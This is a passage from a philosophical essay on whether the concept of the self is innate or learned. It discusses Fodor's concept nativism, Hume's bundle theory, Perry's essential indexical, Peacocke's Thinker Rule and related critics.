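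In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and an essay of 1981, Fodor turned this into a general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing the hypothesis against experience.
2. To form a hypothesis, they need the concepts that it contains.
3. If the concept they are learning has simpler concepts as parts, they can put the hypothesis together from those. If it is primitive, only the concept itself will do.
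4. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.

Suppose that SELF is primitive, and that a girl sees a child in a shop window and wonders whether it is her own reflection. She can test the hypothesis "this is me" by waving, but she can't form it unless she can already think of herself as "me". She could instead test whether this is the child in the yellow coat, but that would teach her only about a child in a yellow coat. Looking inward doesn't help either, because asking whether a certain pain is hers also uses the concept she is supposed to be learning.

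This is the rationalist's argument from priority, backed by a theory of what learning is. It works only for the concept of a minimal self, because someone who already had that concept could build the concept of a lasting self by adding simplicity and sameness over time.

Fodor also thought that very few concepts have simpler concepts as parts, because attempts to define them keep failing. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, go through his example of the verb "paint". Defining it as "cover with paint" fails because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders hasn't painted them. Adding that somebody must do the covering on purpose doesn't fix the definition, because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint on purpose, and he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Fodor tries another repair and finds a counterexample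 to that too.

Fodor concluded that nearly every concept we express with a single word is innate, even CARBURETTOR. He put the number of entries in the Oxford English Dictionary at about half a million, and Cain points out in *50,000 Innate Concepts?* that this implies about half a million innate concepts. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared our ancestors for carburettors. As Laurence and Margolis say, this may be a reason to reject Fodor's conclusion, but it doesn't show which step of his argument is wrong. Putnam's objection also doesn't count against an innate concept of the self, since our ancestors had plenty of use for that concept.

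### Hume's theory of mind without his empiricism

In *Hume Variations* (2003), Fodor claimed Hume as a predecessor. According to Eichman's *Hume and Fodor on Complex Ideas* (2007), Fodor agrees with Hume that we think with mental representations and build complex ones from simple ones. He rejects Hume's empiricism and Hume's reliance on association, which he reads Hume as using to join ideas into thoughts. Fodor can drop the copy principle and keep the rest because an account of how simple ideas combine doesn't depend on where they came from.

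Fodor even claimed that empiricists had always agreed with him about primitive concepts. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) records a talk in which he said that Hume took complex concepts to be learned and primitive ones to be innate. Those aren't Hume's terms, since Hume called impressions innate and simple ideas copies. But Hume didn't think that anyone gets the idea of red by testing hypotheses, since seeing something red is enough. So on Fodor's account, nativists and empiricists both accept unlearned primitives, and disagree about which concepts are primitive. Hume restricts them to copies of things we have sensed or felt. Without that restriction, SELF can be primitive even if nobody ever has an impression of a self.

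However, Hume's example also suggests a weakness in Fodor's argument. If the idea of red copies an impression of red, we don't get the idea by testing a hypothesis, but the content of the impression still explains why we get that idea and not another. Copying is therefore neither learning in Fodor's sense nor an arbitrary effect of experience.

One of Fodor's criticisms of Hume bears directly on the self. Hume's empiricism requires that everything in a complex idea come from its parts. But the thought that John kissed Sue has the same parts as the thought that Sue kissed John, so the mind must contribute something by how it arranges them. Eichman suggests on Hume's behalf that the idea of kissing might include the idea that somebody kisses and somebody gets kissed, but admits that this doesn't determine which of them is John.

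Hume could find no impression of anything's *having* a perception, but perhaps he didn't need one if the mind can arrange ideas without first having an impression of the arrangement. Someone who can think "the stone is grey" can replace the greyness with a pain and think "something is in pain". This is close to what Kant said about the concept of substance. But a child who thinks that something is in pain has not yet thought that she herself is.

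### Three accounts of triggering

In his early work, Fodor said that experience triggers the concepts we can't learn, meaning that it causes us to have them without giving us any evidence about what they apply to. A blow to the head might do the same. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of someone who acquires the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan. Suppose that a girl first thinks "I" when a nettle stings her. On Fodor's account, the sting triggered the concept if it caused her to have it without giving her any evidence about what it applies to, and a loud bang might have done as well.

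Fodor later wrote that we can trigger only a concept that is "there, genetically specified, waiting to be triggered". Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, quotes this remark and objects that Fodor gives no good reason for it. Experience might instead prompt an innate mechanism to make a concept that wasn't there before. Japola-DesVergnes accuses Descartes of the same unjustified inference from an innate faculty to innate ideas. Regius had said that the faculty was enough.

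Stich (2011), in *The Idea of Innateness*, first published in 1975, begins with Descartes's comparison of innate ideas to gout. We might say that people have a disease innately if its symptoms would normally appear at the right age. But every child normally comes to believe that dropped things fall, and hardly anyone wants to call that belief innate. So Stich considers a different model, which he finds suggested in Plato and the linguist Noam Chomsky, that compares what goes into the mind with what comes out. If a belief is richer than the experiences that led to it, the mind must have supplied the difference. When experience contributes very little, it is like a switch on a tape recorder, which starts the message but doesn't supply it.

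By this standard nearly all our beliefs are partly innate. Someone who has watched a few dozen armadillos eat, and concludes that all armadillos are omnivorous, believes more than the observations imply. Even Hume's account of how we form beliefs about the world relies on an inborn tendency to go beyond the evidence. Stich says the interesting question is *how far* a belief is innate.

Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, defends this account for mental abilities in general. If a young bird that has never heard its species' song grows up to sing it, the bird must have supplied much of the song. The song would be no less innate if we discovered that the bird also needs testosterone to sing, because the hormone carries no information about the tune. Likewise, the girl's concept of herself would be innate to the extent that what she went on to think went beyond what the sting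 and her earlier experience provided.

The philosophers Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels suggest a third account, on which a trait is innate if psychology can't explain how we acquire it. A psychologist can explain why a woman believes it is raining by citing what she saw and what she inferred from it. But only biologists may be able to explain how her visual system came to detect edges. Samuels adds that the trait must develop normally, because otherwise knowledge of Latin could count as innate in someone who got it from a pill that rewired their brain. The girl's concept would be innate if no mental process led her from the sting to the thought "I", and if children normally come to think "I" in this way.

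If Reid was right that a sensation is nothing like a mind and that we don't reason from one to the other, all three accounts support his claim that sensations suggest a mind to us. The accounts differ on Kant, at least as Kitcher reads him. On that reading, we produce the thought of a single "I" by checking whether our representations belong together. Checking is a mental process, so Samuels should say that the "I" is not innate, though the tendency to check may be. Khalidi could call the "I" largely innate, because when we hear a melody, our ears supply the notes but no information about a listener. If checking is a rational process, then experience doesn't trigger the "I" at all by Fodor's early standard.

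The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* points out that we can sensibly ask what is innate without a settled account of innateness, just as we can ask what we know without a settled account of knowledge. This approach works when the accounts agree, but a philosopher who says that experience triggers the concept of a self needs to choose among them, because evidence for one claim may be evidence against another.

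### Three bits

A trigger can carry much less information than the concept it brings on. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a mind stores eight concepts and that spelling out any one of them from scratch would take 200 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A cue that selects one of the eight carries at most three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can single out one item from eight (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The other 197 bits must come from the mind. If any experience at all would bring on the same concept, the cue carries no bits.

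This supports the rationalists only up to a point. It takes three bits to select one of a jukebox's eight records. It also takes three bits to set the dial on a machine that has no records and composes a different tune at each of eight settings. Both machines supply the tune, but only the jukebox has it stored. So if very little information goes in, it may follow only that the mind supplies a concept's content, not that the concept was there all along. That would be enough for Kant, who thought we make such concepts, but not for anyone who thinks we are born with them.

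### Doorknobs and giraffes

Fodor noticed that his own account, on which experience triggers a concept as a brute cause, doesn't explain why people usually get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and never from giraffes. If a trigger needs no rational connection with the concept it brings on, we should expect unrelated things to trigger some concepts. Learning would explain the pattern easily, since doorknobs are the best source of evidence about doorknobs.

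Natural selection might explain why some concepts are triggered by the things they represent. An animal that began to think about snakes when it saw a snake would probably live longer than one that began when it saw a pond. But doorknobs are too recent for natural selection to have made seeing one trigger the concept of a doorknob.

In *Concepts* (1998), Fodor answered that what makes something a doorknob is partly how it strikes us. A doorknob just is the kind of thing that minds like ours come to think about after meeting typical doorknobs, so it is no surprise that typical doorknobs make us think about doorknobs. Laurence and Margolis call this ingenious but think it is simpler and more natural to say that we notice what doorknobs are like, remember it, and use it to recognise others. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that we don't usually get concepts by confirming definitions,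 but denies that experience merely triggers most of them, since the experiences that lead to a concept aren't arbitrary and we process them in thought. Antony (2020), in *Not Rational, But Not Brutely Causal Either*, argues that Fodor overlooked a kind of cause that isn't rational but is still intelligible. Hume's copying seems to be a cause of this kind.

The problem takes an unusual form for the self. We can ask why doorknobs and not giraffes give us DOORKNOB because we meet both. But if every experience belongs to someone, a child never has an experience that would be an inappropriate occasion for thinking "I". A sting, a smell and a loud bang are equally appropriate. Someone who thinks that experience presents a self will say that they all work because each one presents a self. A follower of Fodor can say that they all work because the concept is so easily triggered that any experience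 will do. Since we can't compare experiences that belong to someone with experiences that don't, the fact that the triggers are appropriate gives us no reason to prefer either explanation.

Most rationalists would also find it awkward to apply Fodor's answer about doorknobs to selves, because being a self would then depend partly on what strikes minds like ours as a self. Hume might accept something like this, since he thought the mind's habits lead us to believe in a lasting self. But Descartes and Reid thought that the "I" exists and can be known, regardless of how it strikes anyone.

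### What does an experience contain?

The account that Stich describes and Khalidi defends works only if we can tell when an experience contains too little to supply a concept. Stich admits that nobody has shown how to measure this. The usual measures of information apply to sentences, not experiences. They also assign almost no information to truths of logic, so they would rule out what many nativists consider the best examples of innate knowledge. Khalidi, in *Innate Cognitive Capacities*, replies that we can often compare what goes in with what comes out without assigning numbers to either.

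Khalidi seems right about birds. We can record the adult song and make sure that a young bird never hears it. But we can't bring up a child who has experiences without ever being aware of having them, and if we could, we might not agree on what we had withheld. Hume would say that the nettle's sting contains only a pain, in which case the concept of a self goes far beyond it. Galen Strawson would say that the sting also contains a subject, in which case the concept may not go beyond it at all. Comparing the concept with the experience can't settle the dispute between rationalists and philosophers who say that we experience a self, because they disagree about what the experience contains.

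The meaning of "contain" is also unclear here. A tree's rings contain information about its age in the sense that we can work out its age from them. If an experience can't occur without someone who has it, then a sting contains information about a subject in the same sense. But this can't be enough to supply the concept of a subject, since a tree contains information about its age without having the concept of age. The sting would have to present its subject to the girl as a subject, and rationalists will say that it can do so only because her mind has contributed the concept.

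On the weaker meaning, then, experience contains the self too easily, and on the stronger one we can't tell whether it does without deciding what the mind contributes. Other concepts raise the same problem. A photograph of a doorknob contains enough for us to recognise what it shows, but someone who had never encountered a door could study it at length and see only a brass ball on a stalk. Nobody would conclude that DOORKNOB must be innate, because we know how people find out about doors. The rationalist's case for the self is stronger mainly because it is harder to say what else a child would need to find out.

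### Fodor's later answers

Fodor gave up his extreme nativism in *Concepts*. Cowie discusses this retraction in *Mad Dog Nativism* and finds it puzzling that the position had gone virtually unchallenged for more than twenty years. Fodor still denied that we learn primitive concepts, but no longer thought they had to be innate. He said that RED requires only an innate sensory system that makes red things strike us as they do, and a sensory system isn't a concept. In the 2005 talk he pointed out that animals acquire things in ways that are neither learning nor mere growth, as when a young bird imprints on its mother.

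At the same time he extended his argument to complex concepts. To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, he argued, you must think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can think about that already has the concept BACHELOR. He concluded that nobody can learn any concept.

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer with the example of a woman learning a Scottish country dance by watching her classmates. She tries to describe the sequence of moves to herself and corrects her mistakes until only one move is missing, and then she sees what it is. She has done all the testing by the time she puts the whole sequence together, so the testing didn't require the concept of the whole dance. This refutes Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a complex concept by testing hypotheses. But it doesn't show that primitive concepts can be learned this way, because the dancer already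 had concepts of all the moves.

In *LOT 2* (2008), his sequel to *The Language of Thought*, Fodor suggested that we acquire concepts in two stages. First we learn what typical examples are like, which he accepts is real learning. Then the brain produces the concept by a process that psychology can't describe. In the case of the self, a child might first build up a picture of one particular human being, whose hands move when she tries to move them and whose bruises hurt. A process in her brain would then enable her to think "I".

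Laurence and Margolis objected to an earlier version of this proposal, arguing that an unknown process in the brain gives us no idea why we acquire the concepts we do. Their objection is especially strong for the concept of a self, because a child could have a very detailed picture of one human being without realising that the human being is herself. Everybody wanted an explanation of how she gets from that picture to the thought "she is me", and Fodor attributes this step to the brain without explaining it.

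### Could a child learn the concept after all?

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children can learn concepts they had no way of expressing before. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) calls the process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her best-known example is number. A child first memorises "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. She then connects the first few words with groups of things small enough to take in at a glance. Eventually she notices that the next word in the list goes with one more thing in the group, and she extends this to words like "seven", which until then were placeholders without a meaning.

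Rule and Piantadosi report the philosopher Georges Rey's reply that if children can reach the concept SEVEN in this way, their minds must always have had the resources to express it, and they have only learned to use those resources. Rey has a point, because the child couldn't notice the pattern without some way of representing "one more". But Rule and Piantadosi argue that his notion of innateness is empty. A notion this broad may again face Locke's objection that it would make every theorem of geometry innate in anyone able to understand it.

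Bootstrapping might work for "I" too. A child hears "I", "you" and "she" before she understands them. She could learn to use them together, as the philosopher Ned Block says he learned "energy", "momentum" and "mass" together in his first physics course, without defining any of them in words he already knew. She hears other people say "I'm hungry" as they reach for food, and learns to say it herself when she feels hungry. She doesn't need to check who is hungry first, so she never tests a hypothesis that contains SELF.

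A rationalist can answer that so far the child has only learned to make a noise when she is hungry, which a parrot might also do. To understand "I", she must grasp that she is one of the people who can say it. This is a good objection to the first stage of the story, but the child, unlike the parrot, goes on to draw conclusions. If she hears that everyone who is hungry should come to the table, she comes. Block thinks that a concept's connections with other thoughts at least partly determine its content. On that view, she may eventually learn enough of these connections to have the concept, even though no single lesson supplied it. Laurence and Margolis object that, for most concepts, nobody has worked out which connections matter.

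They propose first asking what it takes to have a concept, a question Fodor skipped, and then asking how somebody could come to meet that condition. They illustrate this with Fodor's own theory, on which a concept is about dogs if dogs cause us, in the right way, to use it. A cat on a dark night may also make us think DOG, but only because dogs do, whereas dogs would make us think DOG even if cats didn't.

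A child could come to meet this condition without testing any hypothesis about dogs. She sees a dog, opens a new mental record for it, and notes its shape, its bark and how it moves. She also assumes that things of this sort share some hidden nature. Laurence and Margolis support this with experiments on how children extend new words. In one, three-year-olds learned that an oddly shaped object was "a dax". They then accepted 95 per cent of new objects of that shape as daxes, but only 60 per cent of objects of other shapes. Once the child has learned enough about dogs in this way, dogs reliably make her use the new record, and realistic toy dogs stop fooling her. By Fodor's own theory, she now has the concept DOG. The concept has no simpler concepts as parts, because she could correct almost any of her beliefs about dogs and still be thinking about dogs.

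If the proposal works for DOG, it refutes Fodor's general claim that nobody can learn a primitive concept. Laurence and Margolis admit that it is only a sketch, and that every theory of what makes a concept about something has serious difficulties. But because Fodor claimed that such learning was impossible, a plausible sketch is enough to cast doubt on his claim.

As it stands, the sketch doesn't fit the self. If Shoemaker is right, I don't recognise myself in introspection by my shape or any other feature, so a record of features isn't what makes my "I"-thoughts about me. Laurence and Margolis expect different concepts to work in different ways, and the earlier comparison with a doorbell suggests how the concept of a self might work. If my mind puts everything I notice by introspection into one record, that record will be about me without my having to find out whose it is. But it is doubtful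 that I *learned* to have such a record. A child has to gather information about dogs before she has a record about dogs, whereas this record would be about her from the first entry.

Rule and Piantadosi object to a different step in Fodor's argument. They argue that a concept may lack simpler concepts as parts and still have parts of another kind. This would help empiricists who say that the mind starts with abilities and not with a concept of itself. A child's ability to tell her own movements from other people's isn't a concept, and neither is her tendency to protect whatever hurts. If she could build SELF from such abilities, she wouldn't need to express the concept in a hypothesis first. Rule and Piantadosi also deny that having a concept is all or nothing, so there may have been no moment at which the nettle or anything else gave the girl the concept. But they are writing about concepts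 in general, and an empiricist would still have to explain how these particular abilities produce the thought "I".

### A nativist can accept learning

Laurence and Margolis reject Fodor's argument without becoming empiricists. Even their account of how a child learns DOG relies on inborn tendencies to attend to shape and to expect hidden natures. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, they argue that nativists and empiricists can both accept that people learn many concepts, and that the real disagreement is about what people start with. Empiricists think a few all-purpose abilities are enough. Laurence and Margolis think we also start with some innate concepts and many learning mechanisms for particular subjects. They defend this mainly with evidence about development, other animals and what people everywhere have in common, not by claiming that learning is impossible.

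On their view, a nativist could be right about the self even if every child has to learn to think "I". The nativist would be right if the child learns it with a mechanism specially suited to information about herself, rather than with the same abilities she uses to learn about dogs and doorknobs. This claim is weaker than Descartes's or Reid's, but easier to test.

Even if a child acquires a concept through a specialised mechanism, that mechanism might still get the concept's content from experience. One way to approach whether it does is to ask what would have happened if her experience had been different. If she had grown up among wolves and never met a dog, she would have acquired WOLF instead of DOG. But if the doorbell comparison is right, no change in her experience would have made her "I" refer to somebody else, though it might have changed what she believed about herself.

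This favours the rationalists, because it suggests that experience contributes much less to SELF than to DOG. But it may not be the kind of support they want, since a doorbell's wiring also determines which house it serves, and nobody thinks the bell has an innate concept of the house. Hume could say that a mind has one record for the perceptions in its own bundle, and that "I" is only the label on that record.

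## What the concept of "I" contains, and whether it is true of anything

Rationalists say that the concept of the self contains more than experience can supply. Hume can resist them by reducing the concept to what experience can supply, as he did with the idea of a cause. The reduced concept is the idea of a system of connected perceptions, which Hume calls "the true idea of the human mind".

Rationalists complain that this isn't the concept we use when we think "I". They need an argument, because Hume can explain why people might believe their concept is richer than it is. The best modern argument comes from the American philosopher John Perry, who was writing about belief, not innate ideas.

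### The shopper and the trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never caught anyone. When he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart, he stopped to rearrange the sack. Perry asks what he came to believe at that moment.

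The obvious explanation for why John Perry stopped is that he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, believing that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well.

A longer description fails in the same way. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might also have been wrong, for instance if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, yet he would still have been right to think "I am making a mess".

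Seeing an image of himself wouldn't help Perry either. He imagines mirrors at both ends of the counter, so that he sees a reflection of a reflection of himself and takes it for the shopper he is chasing. He points and thinks, truly, "he is making a mess". But he pushes his cart faster to catch the man, because he doesn't realize that he is looking at himself.

Hume's trimmed concept of the self, the idea of a system of perceptions, seems to leave out the thought "that's me". A woman could read a complete record of the perceptions in her own mind, including which caused which, and feel sorry for the person it described without realising that she was that person. Hume might reply that she lacks only a feeling, since he distinguishes our idea of our own identity from the concern we take in ourselves. But she would start to feel that concern *because* she had realised that the record described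 her.

Hume's best option is to let a person pick out her system of perceptions from the inside, as the one that includes *this* pain. *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference* (Howell 2006) defends a roughly descriptive account of how we refer to ourselves, meant to respect both Hume's report that he found only impressions and Descartes's certainty that he was thinking. *Guarantee and Reflexivity* discusses John Campbell's general objection to descriptive accounts, which is that whatever description X we propose, it will generally make sense to ask "But am I X?" The question sounds odd if X is "the one who has this pain", but perhaps only because we already take the pains we feel to be our own.

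Perry's example supports the rationalists less than they might hope, because the same thing happens with "now". A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only on realising that it starts *now*. No description of the time can replace "now" in explaining why the professor moved, yet nobody concludes that "now" stands for something hidden from experience.

Perry concludes only that we must distinguish *what* people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will look in their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. Perry has no decisive argument against the alternative view that "I" expresses a private thought only he can have, but he sees no need for it. On his view, anyone can believe what he discovered in the supermarket, but only he can believe it by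 thinking "I".

### Is "I" special?

Words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where, are called *indexicals*. In their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that Perry had not shown indexicals to be special. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they point out that explanations of action often fail when we replace one word with another for the same thing. Suppose a woman follows the trail of sugar to a man in a grey coat, intending to scold him, but laughs when she sees that he is her brother. Her belief that her brother was making the mess helps explain her laughter, but the explanation fails if we replace "her brother" with "the man in the grey coat".

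This weakens Perry's case but doesn't help Hume, because if "I" resists replacement as ordinary names do, we still can't build it from descriptions. It is a bigger problem for the rationalists, because a concept may resist analysis and still come from experience. The woman's concept of her brother, for example, may not be equivalent to any description of him either, yet she got it by growing up with him.

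Cappelen and Dever also deny that people always need to think about themselves in order to act. In their example, Herman believes his daughter Nora is in danger, wants her not to be hurt, and believes closing the door will keep her safe. He can close it without thinking of himself as her father or as the person near the door. Schellenberg (2016), in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content*, makes a related point about perception by comparing a map with a dot labelled "here" to one with a dot labelled "me". She argues that "here", together with directions such as up and left, is enough to guide our movements. Morgan, in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, agrees that we can act intentionally without first-person thought, but holds that we must still think of the present time as "now".

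José Bermúdez tried to show that "I" is needed to explain action after all. Suppose that François believes that François is about to be shot, and ducks. He might not have ducked if he had believed that he was somebody else, so Bermúdez concludes that a complete explanation must include a belief about who *he* is. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, reply that explanations take normal conditions for granted. A thirsty woman who drinks a glass of water wouldn't have done so if she had believed that it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but we can explain why she drank without mentioning torture.

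The reply works well for François, who presumably knows his own name, but less well for someone with amnesia. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that such a person can believe that he himself is lost, and act on that belief by asking for directions, without believing it of anyone under a name or description. The reviewer also doubts that we can explain deliberation without "I". When Margo decides to play tennis, she intends that *she* will play, and it would be strange to say that she could intend to perform somebody else's action.

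Perry has since said that many critics misunderstood him. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) denies that we need an inner word or "indexical idea" to perceive and act. If he sees a full mug of beer on the table and reaches for it, he learns something about his own situation and does something for himself. But he doesn't have to represent himself to do this, because humans are built so that the person who sees and reaches in this way usually gets the beer.

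If that is right, it supports the empiricists' reply to arguments from priority, which is that the mind needs a prior ability rather than a prior concept. But it doesn't explain what people add when they begin to think "I".

### A rule in place of an idea

If "I" is neither a description nor an image, something else must determine whom it refers to. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke thinks that we identify a concept by the condition a thing must meet for the concept to refer to it. *Truly Understood*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces this view to the German logician Gottlob Frege. For "I", the condition is being the producer of the thought in which "I" occurs. Costanzo's review *The Mirror of the World* (2016) reports that Peacocke calls this the Thinker Rule.

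*Guarantee and Reflexivity* defends a similar rule with the example of Oedipus, who has killed Laius and solved the Sphinx's riddle. Oedipus thinks "the solver of the Sphinx's riddle killed Laius" without realising that he is the solver. His thought is about himself only because he happens to be the solver. His wife Jocasta could have had the same thought about him. When he thinks "I killed Laius", the thought is about him because he is the one thinking it, and if Jocasta had thought it, it would have been about her. Oedipus can sensibly wonder whether "the solver of the riddle" refers to him, but not whether "I" does.

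The rule would be useless if Oedipus had to consult it. He would need to find out who was thinking the thought, and he would already have to think "I" to recognise that person as himself. *Guarantee and Reflexivity* therefore proposes that people follow the rule without representing it. They produce the thought "I" directly, and they are disposed to treat the person they are thinking about as the person thinking. Someone who thinks "I have a headache" takes a painkiller without first asking whose headache it is.

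This account undercuts both Hume and the rationalists. We don't need to be presented with a thinker to follow the rule, so we don't need the impression that Hume asks for as the source of the idea of the self. We also don't need a stored idea of a subject, which the rationalists infer we must have and experience didn't supply. Philosophers use the concept of a thinker to *state* the rule, but we can follow it without that concept, just as a child can form plurals without the concept of a noun.

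Peacocke also answers Hume more directly. According to Costanzo, he says that we attend to ourselves only by attending to something else, such as a reflection or a hand, and that Hume was wrong to conclude from this that there is no subject. But Hume's main argument used the copy principle to conclude that we have no *idea* of a simple, lasting self. The rule is a better answer to that argument, because it explains how we can think "I" meaningfully without a matching impression. Hume might reply that "I" and "now" don't express ideas, only ways of using the ideas we have, which would bring him close to agreeing with Perry.

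On this account, the concept of "I" is coherent but contains very little. A person who follows the rule is not thereby thinking of something simple, immaterial or lasting. If the bundle view is right, "I" refers to the bundle that produced the thought. So the rationalists are right that experience doesn't supply the content of "I", but that content includes nothing Hume wanted to deny.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that such rules are circular. Suppose we explain "I" as the word people use to speak of themselves. Oedipus was speaking of himself when he spoke of the solver of the riddle. To exclude that case, we have to mean speaking of oneself *as "I"*, which is what we wanted to explain. *Guarantee and Reflexivity* answers that we can't explain every mental ability in terms of others, and that the ability to refer to oneself may be basic. This is reasonable, but it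 doesn't explain where that ability comes from.

Morgan (2019), in *The Demonstrative Model of first-person thought*, objects instead that the notion of a rule is unclear here, and that no version of the simple rule is both plausible and a real alternative to a demonstrative model, on which "I" works somewhat as "that" does. When I think "that apple", seeing the apple helps determine what I am thinking about. If "I" is similar, our awareness of ourselves may help determine whom we are thinking about, and the view that we derive the concept from inner awareness would be harder to dismiss.

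### Must we be born able to follow the rule?

*Guarantee and Reflexivity* suggests that people must be "wired" not to question whom their own "I" refers to. This describes what the ability must be like but doesn't explain how we acquire it. A fluent reader recognises the word "dog" without sounding out the letters, but she once had to learn to do so. An adult may likewise produce "I" without going through simpler mental steps, even if she went through them as a child. The paper also allows that acquiring the ability may require introspection, feeling one's own body or awareness of other people, although none of these appears in the rule.

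Fodor would say that a child can't learn the rule for "I", because she would have to test the hypothesis that "I" refers to *her*. But people can learn to follow a rule by practice. Children learn to add by working through sums, and someone who has mastered addition will accept 2 + 5 = 7 as readily as 2 + 4 = 6. A child might learn to use "I" the same way, if other people correct her mistakes.

Practice has to start from something, though. Nobody teaches a child that an itch on her back is a reason for *her* to scratch. Her nerves connect what she feels with what she does, without passing through anyone else's body. Something inborn therefore seems necessary, but it could be a disposition rather than a concept, and empiricists wouldn't lose much by conceding that. Descartes could say that such a disposition is all he meant by an innate idea, and Regius could say that it shows why we don't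 need innate ideas.

Peacocke thinks there is an intermediate stage. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Mirror of the World*, he grounds the concept "I" in a more primitive way of representing oneself, which he writes as a small "i". Like "I", it refers to the subject without describing it, but a creature can have it without being able to reason or judge. This might explain how a child comes to think "I", but it wouldn't end the dispute about origins, because we could still ask whether "i" is triggered by experience or derived from it. Schellenberg doubts that we need this stage to explain how creatures perceive and move around.

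### An innate concept could be an innate error

Even if the concept of a self is innate, it might be true of nothing. This is less of a risk for the minimal self, because "I" refers to whoever thinks it. It would fail to refer only if a thought could occur with nobody to think it and no bundle of perceptions to produce it, as Hume supposed that hunger might exist by itself.

However, the rule covers only one thought at a time. A man thinks "I promised to phone her, so I should phone her", and assumes that the one who promised is the one who should phone. We couldn't reason at all without such assumptions, but making them is no evidence that the same thing had both thoughts.

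Peacocke's own account allows that a person can be mistaken about having existed earlier. He thinks a subject lasts as long as the physical system that brings its perceptions, thoughts and actions together, and that this system can survive gradual repairs, as a car can. If something replaced every part of a woman's brain in half a second, the resulting person would believe she had been there all along. Peacocke says she would be under "an illusion of identity over time". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this hard to believe, because her stream of consciousness would have continued without a break. Kant's example of a series of substances, each passing its conscious states to the next, raises the same difficulty. Whether Peacocke or the reviewer is right, the woman's confidence that she had been there all along wouldn't settle the question.

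Anyone who argues from an innate concept of a lasting self to the existence of such a self therefore needs some guarantee that the concept is true of something. Descartes relied on God, who he believed would not let him go wrong about what he clearly understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual objection, known as the Cartesian Circle, that Descartes proves God guarantees his insights by relying on insights that need the guarantee. Even if he could answer this objection, he would still have to show that a lasting self is among the things he clearly understands.

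According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers argues that an innate belief counts as knowledge if the process that made it innate tends to produce true beliefs, and that natural selection is such a process. He applies this to principles of everyday psychology, for example that injuries tend to cause pain and that pain makes it hard to concentrate. The encyclopedia replies that this theory of knowledge is controversial. It also makes innate knowledge hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, since an experience causes the belief in both cases and the two processes may be equally reliable.

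Natural selection gives us more reason to trust some inborn beliefs than others. People who didn't expect injuries to hurt would have injured themselves more often, so we have some reason to trust an inborn belief that injuries hurt. Caring about their future hunger and storing food also helped our ancestors survive, but it would have helped equally whether each of them was a simple, unchanging thing or a bundle of connected perceptions. Selection could have given us the belief in a lasting self either way, so it gives us no reason to think that the belief is true. Kant's objection to implanted concepts, that they would show only how we must think, applies here too.

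### Could Hume have been a nativist?

Hume says that we have a "natural propension" to imagine that the mind is simple and stays the same. We correct this mistake when we reflect, but "we cannot long sustain our philosophy" and soon fall back into it. A present-day nativist could take this to mean that belief in a lasting self is innate and false. The rationalists would then be right about where the concept comes from, and Hume would be right that it is not true of anything.

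However, Hume describes a general tendency, not an inborn concept of a self. The same tendency leads people to say that a parish has rebuilt the same church, even if the old one was brick and the new one is stone, and nobody thinks the concept of a church is innate. Hume also thinks that the ideas we confuse come from experience, and he calls the hidden principle we invent to excuse the confusion "unintelligible", which is a stronger criticism than calling it unreal.

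To become a nativist about the concept, Hume would have to accept Reid's argument that people can't invent a new simple notion by mistake. He could then say that nature gave us the notion of an owner of perceptions, and that we wrongly apply it to our own minds. But he would have to give up the copy principle and his quick argument from the lack of an impression. If the belief in a lasting self makes sense, he has to argue that it is false, or at least unjustified. He could still say that we would have the belief whether or not it was true, and that connections among perceptions account for memory and for our concern about the future, but those arguments would leave the lasting self unsupported without refuting it.

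## What infants and animals show

Philosophers who disagree about what they find by looking inward can still ask when children begin to think about themselves and what causes it. Psychologists have tested newborns, toddlers and monkeys to find out, and a few have tried to speed up the process.

### What each side should expect

If experience only triggers the concept of a self, a little experience of various kinds should be enough, and children who lead very different lives should acquire the concept at about the same age. If children derive it from experience, those with more of the relevant experience should acquire it sooner.

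The age at which children acquire a concept of self is not a strict test of whether experience triggers the concept or supplies it. Every baby feels pains and hears sounds, so a concept derived from such common experiences would also appear on a regular schedule. A nativist can allow for delays, because an inborn trait may need favourable conditions, as growth needs food. The most useful studies therefore change what children experience, or compare children whose experience differs in ways relevant to the self.

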